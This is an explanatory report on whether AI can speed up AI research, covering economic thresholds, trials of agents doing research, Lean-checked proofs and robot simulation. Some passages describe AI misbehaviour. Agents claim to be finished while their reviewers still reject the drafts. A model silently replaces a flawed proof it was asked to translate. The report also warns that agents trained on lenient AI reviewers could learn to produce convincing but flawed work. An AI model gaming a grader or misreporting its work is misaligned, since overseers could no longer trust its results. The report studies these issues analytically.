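return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which combines staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the last quantity, they use the index's historical rise of about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit on a natural log scale). They assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

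The remaining quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points since early 2025. This gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost 12-fold gain over those 16 points.

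Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would give less than 3% per point. Even that may be too high, because research effort depends on compute as well as staff productivity. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

The threshold is even less certain than the estimate. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions about growth, with the figure of 6.5 points held fixed.

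| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |

The best guess in Epoch's review is tenfold growth in efficiency, with an 80% chance that the value is between 2 and 50. At tenfold growth, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. Growth of 1.5-fold is an estimate for small models and may be closer to what a company could achieve without larger training runs. The last row shows the result if research effort has recently grown much faster. This is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

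Company spending provides a check on the 9% estimate that doesn't rely on self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older studies that a one-point improvement in a model has about the same effect as running 15–30% more copies of it. If companies spend their money efficiently, the improvement raises research effort by that 15–30% multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For research effort to rise by 15%, that share would have to be at least half, and even a 9% rise would require about 30–60%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, which is another reason to suspect that the reported gains are too large.

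### Experiments that could settle the question

Historical data cannot show what happens when compute stops growing, because compute has kept growing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A company could learn more by randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but consider it expensive, and suggest making it cheaper by using AIs instead of human researchers.

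Using AI researchers would also make the experiment more informative, because a company can run 100 times as many of them on the same project but cannot give a team 100 times as many people. With equal weights, twice as much thinking makes progress 1.38 times as fast when r is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast when r is 0, and no company has enough teams to detect such a small difference. With 100 times as much thinking, progress is 3.9 times as fast when r is −0.4 and 10 times as fast when r is 0. The results would apply only to research that AI can already do, and the experiment would have to last long enough for teams to change how they work.

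Another proposal is to give some researchers a better model than others and measure how much more they achieve. Those measurements would replace the self-reports behind the 9% figure. To find out how far small experiments can be trusted, researchers could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons with much more compute. The largest tests would need the resources of a leading AI company.

Companies could also publish more about their spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask for yearly figures on experimental compute, the compute used to run AI researchers, and staff, with researchers counted separately from engineers. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research compute only because they were going public. Denain and Wu hope to learn more when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. Even a few years of figures from one of these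 companies would show whether the ratio of research to training compute stays constant, as Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

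## Trials in which AI agents do AI research

Several groups have tested how well AI does a researcher's job by giving AI agents research projects and grading the results. The agents do very well when a program can score each idea quickly, but they have done much worse when they had to judge ideas themselves.

### Five minutes per idea

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a program that lets an AI agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts text it was not trained on (Karpathy, 2026). It keeps the edit if the score improves, discards it if not, and then tries another. The agent can change the model's design and how the model learns, but not the file that prepares the data and calculates the score.

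The length of each test, five minutes, limits how many experiments the agent can run. Karpathy expects about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night, which leaves almost no time for thinking between runs. If the agent thought for a minute before each run, it would complete 10 an hour. Thinking 30 times faster would raise that to 11.9, and the most it could reach at any thinking speed is 12. Beyond that, faster thinking on a single chip can help only if the agent uses it to choose better experiments.

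Better choices could help a great deal, because most of the agent's ideas fail. According to Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 attempts. An agent that needed only 17 or 18 attempts would have found them in one day. (At 12 an hour, two days allow only 576 experiments, but Karpathy seems to have used a private version of the program for this run.)

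### Whether the gains carried over

Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. That model is part of nanochat, Karpathy's public project for training small language models cheaply. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long a machine with eight H100 chips takes to train a model as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 168 hours in 2019.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Training time (hours) | Reduction |
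|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | Less precise arithmetic | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | More text per training step | 2.76 | 5% |
| 4 March | Different training data | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | Changes found by the agent | 1.80 | 11% |

The agent had tested its changes on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on a 24-layer one. According to nanochat, a quick run of the 12-layer model takes about five minutes on the same kind of machine, so the larger model takes about 24 times as long to train. This is good evidence that small tests can find improvements that work at a somewhat larger size. It is weak evidence about leading AI models, since the larger model costs only about $48 to train.

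Small tests had already misled Karpathy once. He had chosen the amount of text per training step using the 12-layer model, and later found that a 26-layer model did better with twice as much. He then added code that adjusts the amount to the size of the model.

The largest gain on the leaderboard came from a human contributor, who found a dataset that worked after Karpathy had tried several others without success. The agent in the public version could not have found it, because it cannot change the data. The quick score would also have been a poor guide, because it measures how well a model predicts text from a particular dataset, and scores from different datasets are not comparable.

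Karpathy had to use a broader score that combines 22 tests, but it is noisy. When he trained the model seven times with the same settings, it beat GPT-2 in only four runs. An agent relying on that score would need several two-hour runs to judge a small improvement, instead of one five-minute run.

### Reasoning compared with simpler search

Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for better model designs and settings. He replied that his agent was far more powerful than one such method, because it could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared several other AutoML methods with AI agents on Karpathy's task.

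Each method had 24 hours of training time, and every search was repeated three times. The AI models' thinking time did not count towards the 24 hours, so the comparison shows how well each method chose its experiments, as if thinking were instant. Some methods could adjust only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code.

| Method | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's original settings | 0.991 |
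| AI agent adjusting 14 settings (Qwen3.5 27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 |
| AI agent rewriting code (Qwen3.5 27B) | 0.9814 |
| AI agent rewriting code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| Best classical method | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 |
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The best classical method uses statistics to pick settings similar to those that have worked so far. It has no built-in knowledge of language models, but it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, with a gap much smaller than the variation between repeats. Classical methods also matched the code-writing Qwen agent's result about four times faster. Better choices of settings therefore saved testing time in this case, but they came from a simple algorithm.

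The weaker AI models were bad at keeping track of what they had learned. In two of the methods, 48% and 61% of the experiments ran out of memory and crashed, even though the AI could see every earlier failure. Random choice led to crashes in 56% of experiments, and the best classical method in 11%.

In the hybrid, a classical method ran the search and an AI model made suggestions in 30% of the experiments. The hybrid with Opus 4.6 achieved the best result of all, so the model's reasoning helped once another program kept track of the search. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which might need less help.

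These results weaken autoresearch as evidence for the value of fast thinking. A program that does no reasoning can also run 300 experiments in a day, and on this task it would find many of the same gains.

### Two scored tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

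This is a large improvement in less than a year, and it could shorten tests, because faster training code shortens training runs. However, Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, since it depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. A company's main training code has already had years of work, so it probably has much less room for improvement.

Anthropic also set a group of Claude agents a problem from AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's imperfect answers and see how much of its ability survives. The score is the share of a gap that the supervision closes:

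share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, closing half the gap would mean scoring 70%.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings with one another, closed 97%. They used about $18,000 of computing and worked for a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people work in a full-time week. Ten agents running in parallel would finish 800 hours of work in a little over three days.

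Anthropic calls this an open-ended project because the agents chose their own methods. But people had picked the problem and decided how to score it, so the agents always knew whether they were getting closer. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. This limitation matters more for AI progress than the 97% result, because the company would still need slower tests on large models to learn which of the agents' methods are useful.

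### Two research questions without a score

Karpathy doubts that agents' success on measurable tasks will carry over smoothly to other tasks. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he advises researchers to step aside when a task has an objective score, but says AI is worse at anything "softer".

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers online. An agent tried to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's paper.

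One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by altering the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work without access to the right answers, and it must not go off when the data changes in ways that don't hurt the model's accuracy.

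Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and a separate budget for chips. It could search the web, start other agents to help it, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The agents did all the engineering and ran the experiments without help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines, and used hundreds of hours of chip time. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

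The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early ones, but thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen, the writing was hard to follow and the conclusions were unsupported.

Neither agent ran out of time or money. The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%. Both said they were finished hours before the original five-day deadline, although their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day, but it did not rescue either paper.

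### Where the agents' judgement failed

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal workings offer no special help in building such an alarm. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example".

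Suppose an idea works, but a small test reveals the effect only 30% of the time. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test has a 70% chance of losing this one. If it ran three independent tests and dropped the idea only when all three failed, the risk would fall to 34%. The agents had enough time and money to repeat their tests or run larger ones, so they could have avoided this mistake without thinking faster.

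The two agents also made poor use of criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seemed to give serious and minor complaints equal weight, and neither started over with a different approach.

If the agents had thought twice as fast but made the same decisions, they would have written the same papers sooner. Poor judgement can therefore limit research even when thinking is fast and tests are affordable. In the terms of the economic models discussed earlier, the agents lacked research taste.

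Faster thinking might still help indirectly. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the papers were so bad that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the original authors. They tentatively conclude that more reasoning at each step might improve the results, but that more days or money would not. The agents often timed out at the highest reasoning setting, so the main runs used the second highest. A faster model could have reasoned more before each decision without timing out.

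Another run suggests that the problem was not specific to one model. GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, worked on the alarm question with the same budget. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying different hypotheses, and began testing its chosen solution at a larger scale only after most of the budget was gone. Unlike Opus 4.8, which had relied mainly on datasets with artificial changes, GPT-5.6 Sol found one with real changes over time, but its paper had many of the same faults.

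### How far to trust the study

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were bad enough that this doesn't matter, and have published the reviews so others can check.

The task may have been harder than it needed to be. The original research took months and used far more chip time. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative conclusion. A software fault also reset the alarm agent 14 times and the personality agent five times, erasing some of the agent's working memory each time. The personality agent made the same kinds of mistakes despite far fewer resets, so the fault probably wasn't the main cause.

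The study did not include the strongest models available. Anthropic limits what its Fable 5 model can do in advanced AI research, so the team could not use it. The team plans to test newer models on more papers.

The team's leaders include Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy slowly. The team acknowledges that several members are known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is imminent, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the agents' logs. Some of their co-authors disagree with them about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

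Researchers can instead submit AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, reviewers for a workshop accepted one of three papers by an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2. But such reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

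### Whether AI reviewers could supply a score

A reliable AI reviewer would turn open-ended research into a scored task. An agent could revise its paper until the reviewer gave it a high score, and a company could train models to produce work that scored well. Kirgis and colleagues consider this possible because the AI reviewers in their study were better at finding faults than the agents were at fixing them.

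The study cannot establish whether the reviewers are good enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked accurate. The agents' own reviewer was also too generous, usually recommending a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear failure. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. An agent trained to satisfy such a lenient reviewer might learn to write convincing papers with the same flaws.

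A simple next step would be to mix good and bad unpublished papers and see whether AI reviewers rank them as experts do. If they did, faster AI thinking could also speed up part of the slow work of judging research, but the experiments would still take as long.

### How much of AI research has a quick score

Anthropic argues that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does best. On this view, agents could greatly speed up AI progress without having good research taste, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing research directions.

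Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an older essay responding to the forecast *AI 2027*, argues instead that scores such as prediction error are useful for marginal gains but are not the main constraint on AI research. Much of the work is examining data, building intuition and taking expensive gambles. In one example, a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics, an effect nobody had been looking for.

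In a comment on the essay, a reader who considers a rapid intelligence explosion likely replied that the forecast already allows for this. In the forecast, AI that can automate only the engineering makes AI research about 5 times faster. The reader thinks this is too high and estimates 3 times. The larger speed-up, of about 25 times, comes later, when AI also matches the best researchers at the messy parts of research. The essay and the comment therefore differ mainly on how soon AI will acquire the judgement for those parts and how much it can do before then.

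Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to bring rapid gains in efficiency, where success is easy to measure, but not an explosion of progress in general. They add that if many bottlenecks remain, making the parts of research suited to agents a hundred times faster would speed up the whole only slightly. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on how much of research time those parts take up.

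The nanochat leaderboard has an example for each side of the argument. The agent made incremental changes that were easy to score, and they cut training time by 11%. Switching to a new dataset cut it by 27%, but finding that dataset took many failed attempts and a different kind of test. Five entries from one small project are too few to estimate how much of research agents can speed up, but other projects could keep similar records.

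### What the companies measure

Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in its everyday research and engineering work, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. This need not conflict with the two rejected papers, because Anthropic calls a session open-ended when the engineer does not know what the solution will look like, and many such problems still have a clear test of success. In Anthropic's example, a fault had crashed thousands of training jobs, and the engineer could see whether the crashes had stopped. The success rate also depends on another Claude model's judgment of which sessions succeeded.

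A second test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 better 64% of the time.

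Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people made poor choices. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview does about as well on strong choices, it would be the better guide overall only if people made poor choices more than two-thirds of the time. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so the test also doesn't show where they would have led.

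OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, according to Kirgis and colleagues. They point out that the model's 81-page system card does not mention this work. Outsiders can't tell how much faster the project became without knowing how long it would otherwise have taken, and whether the weeks saved were staff time or time until the model was ready.

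## Tests that run inside a computer, from proofs to simulations

AI agents do research best when a program can score each idea, and in mathematics a program can check the whole result. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or training run, so thinking takes up nearly all the time. Engineers cannot prove that a robot will walk, but they can test it in a simulation first, which is much faster than testing a real machine.

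### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Epoch AI all use one called Lean. A person or an AI system writes the theorem as code, with the proof underneath. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions or an earlier result, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

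Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But according to SiliconANGLE (2026), mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

Formal statements are easy to get wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no values and so no maximum. A Lean version that doesn't exclude the empty set is therefore false, and an AI could waste days trying to prove it. Other errors make a hard theorem trivial. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's formal versions changed the original meaning.

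*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 formal statements that Google DeepMind maintains. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have had to fix 291 faulty statements. DeepMind's AlphaProof helps find faults by regularly trying to prove or disprove the library's statements. People who inspect its results mostly discover errors in the statements.

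People have to do this work for each new problem, but not for each attempt to solve it. Once mathematicians have agreed on a statement, Lean can check a thousand attempted proofs of it without their help.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI built a benchmark on this principle. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its answer in Lean.

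According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one in 15 hours and the other in 16. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Together, the five models made 340 attempts, and nobody had to search the 338 failures for a correct proof.

Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software around the model. It solved three more problems.

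| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, so these successes were more expensive than they look. It made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems without success. Automatic checking makes such a search practical because a failed attempt uses computing but no mathematician's time.

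Faster thinking would help a great deal here. Suppose a 16-hour attempt included one hour of running Lean and other programs. Thinking 30 times faster would cut the other 15 hours to half an hour, so the whole attempt would take an hour and a half and be 10.7 times faster. The same improvement made the ten-day research cycle only 2.4 times faster.

Writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch says this was mainly because the proof used a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. The Lean version had to derive that result from first principles, whereas the paper could cite it. Such work should get easier as the library grows.

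### The Navier-Stokes claim

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for proving whether a smooth flow under these equations can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, most people mean the version without such a force by the problem, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

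About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports an output of 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per second for each agent, close to the ordinary speed of today's leading models. The pace therefore came from running many copies, and probably from the quality of their reasoning, rather than from unusually fast thinking. The result also shows that a long proof can involve a lot of parallel work, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the output was duplication.

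OpenAI reduced the risk of proving the wrong statement by using one already in DeepMind's library, with only technical changes. But the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that some intermediate results are stronger in the written paper than in the code. In one case, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, whereas the code needs five. Another bound differs in both its statement and its proof.

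A simpler test shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to translate the proof into Lean. It instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

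The mismatch does not mean that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to use the paper's intermediate results, because the code may not have verified them.

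Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the AI's proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. They want to understand why the equations behave as they do, partly because this could lead to better models of turbulence. Reaching that understanding will take more work beyond the AI's 105 hours.

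### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from a model it had not released. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

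OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error in one of them, which invalidated a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but the share with errors could be higher, since few people had read the manuscripts closely.

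About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The proportion was higher in the summer, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with Lean proofs for its results. The model was producing mathematics faster than OpenAI was formalising it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. He expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

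Independent confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. He expects the community to take time to accept the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release as confirming the results, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group has not endorsed them.

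The Erdős benchmark gives some outside evidence that the model is very capable. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's release with many of them. GPT-6 Astra solved only five in Epoch's attempts. This comparison does not show how much better the new model is, because OpenAI has not released it and Epoch could not run it on the same budget.

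### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Even a correct proof may be too long for anyone to read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step.

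Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the parts that Claude worked out. When the Hindustan Times published *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside his team had reported confirming that the statement in the code is the actual hypothesis. Confirming this takes much less work than reading the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was already 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

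Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed the same day to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem without an outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate they have not released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team has checked it.

OpenAI has been more cautious with another Millennium Prize Problem. It says its model proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until its members are convinced it is correct. Human checking therefore delays the result, however quickly the AI found it.

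Rapid progress in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean AI systems will improve as quickly. A proof can show that an algorithm always gives the right answer, but researchers usually need a training run to find out whether a new training method will make a language model more useful. Understanding AI suggests that the skills behind the Riemann proof may resemble those needed to improve AI models, but says nobody knows whether they do.

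### Months of practice in minutes

Simulations can replace some tests of physical objects. A real robot learning to walk by trial and error has to make each attempt in real time, and someone has to pick it up when it falls. A simulator calculates the robot's motion in small time steps from its weight, its motors and its contact with the ground. A graphics chip can do this for thousands of simulated robots at once. The learning program combines the data from all of them to update the controller they share.

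In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot using 4,096 simulated copies. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about 20. Even if each copy moved no faster than a real robot, together they would get 57 days of practice in 20 minutes.

Humanoid robots are harder to control because they have more joints and fall over more easily. In the 2025 paper *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained walking controllers for them in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The controllers worked on two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

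### Why a robot fails outside the simulation

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when something that works in simulation is tried in the physical world. Simulators simplify friction and the bending of soft parts, and may ignore that motors respond late or weaken as they heat up. Simulated cameras also miss some of the glare and noise in real images. Long training can widen the gap, because a robot may learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator. If its simulated feet never slip, it may learn a way of walking that depends on perfect grip.

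One remedy is to vary the simulation at random, so the controller has to work under many conditions. OpenAI tested this in 2018 with a robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of target positions. When the engineers varied the simulated friction, weights and other properties between trials, the real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero without the variation.

With the variation, the controller needed about 100 years of simulated practice instead of three, which took roughly 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. The extra training is usually worthwhile because computing is cheaper than repairing robots. However, engineers can only vary the properties they have thought of, within ranges they have guessed.

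A more direct remedy is to measure how the real machine behaves and correct the simulator. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues did this in 2023 with a racing drone. They trained it in simulation for about 50 minutes, flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, and measured how its motion and sensor readings differed from the simulation. They then added those differences to the simulator and trained the drone further, after which it won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots.

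In *ASAP*, a 2025 study, Tairan He and colleagues applied the same approach to a humanoid robot. They trained it to copy athletic movements, recorded the real robot's attempts and used the recordings to train a model of the simulator's errors. Practising in the corrected simulation reduced the robot's errors in following the movements by up to 53%. But collecting the data overheated motors and damaged two robots, which limited how much the team could record.

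In *VIRAL*, another 2025 study, He and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk around while putting down and picking up objects. They matched the simulated hands and cameras to the real ones and used up to 64 graphics chips. The real robot repeated the task for up to 54 cycles without training in the physical world. So once a simulator is accurate enough for a task, more computing can replace a lot of physical practice.

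### When a learned model replaces the calculation

Some simulations are slow. Weather services' supercomputers take hours to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move around the planet. FourCastNet, an AI model that learned from past weather, can produce a week's forecast in under two seconds. Scientists could use such models to try thousands of variations where they could previously run only a few dozen.

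In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how FourCastNet handles weather outside its training data. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both were about equally accurate for global weather, but the second could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately.

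The ordinary accuracy score did not reveal this failure, because extreme storms make up so little of the weather. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean region from the training data, the model could forecast them there with some skill because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A fast model can therefore be reliable for new combinations of familiar conditions but fail on conditions more extreme than any in its data. Researchers looking for an unusually strong material or effective drug are often interested in such extremes.

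### When a fast test beats an accurate one

A simulation is a proxy test, a fast or cheap test that stands in for a slower, more reliable one. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley studied the trade-off between speed and accuracy in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a 2016 paper on drug discovery. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory methods had become far faster.

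One model treats drug discovery as a search for rare successes using imperfect tests. A test's accuracy is its correlation with the real outcome in patients, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. In this model, raising the correlation by 0.1 could matter as much as testing ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates.

Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company tests some of them and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the winner's expected quality is the expected highest score multiplied by the correlation between scores and true quality.

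| Test | Candidates tested | Correlation | Expected highest score | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and accurate | 10 | 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Fast proxy | 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Proxy made ten times faster | 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| Proxy made more accurate | 1,000 | 0.6 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

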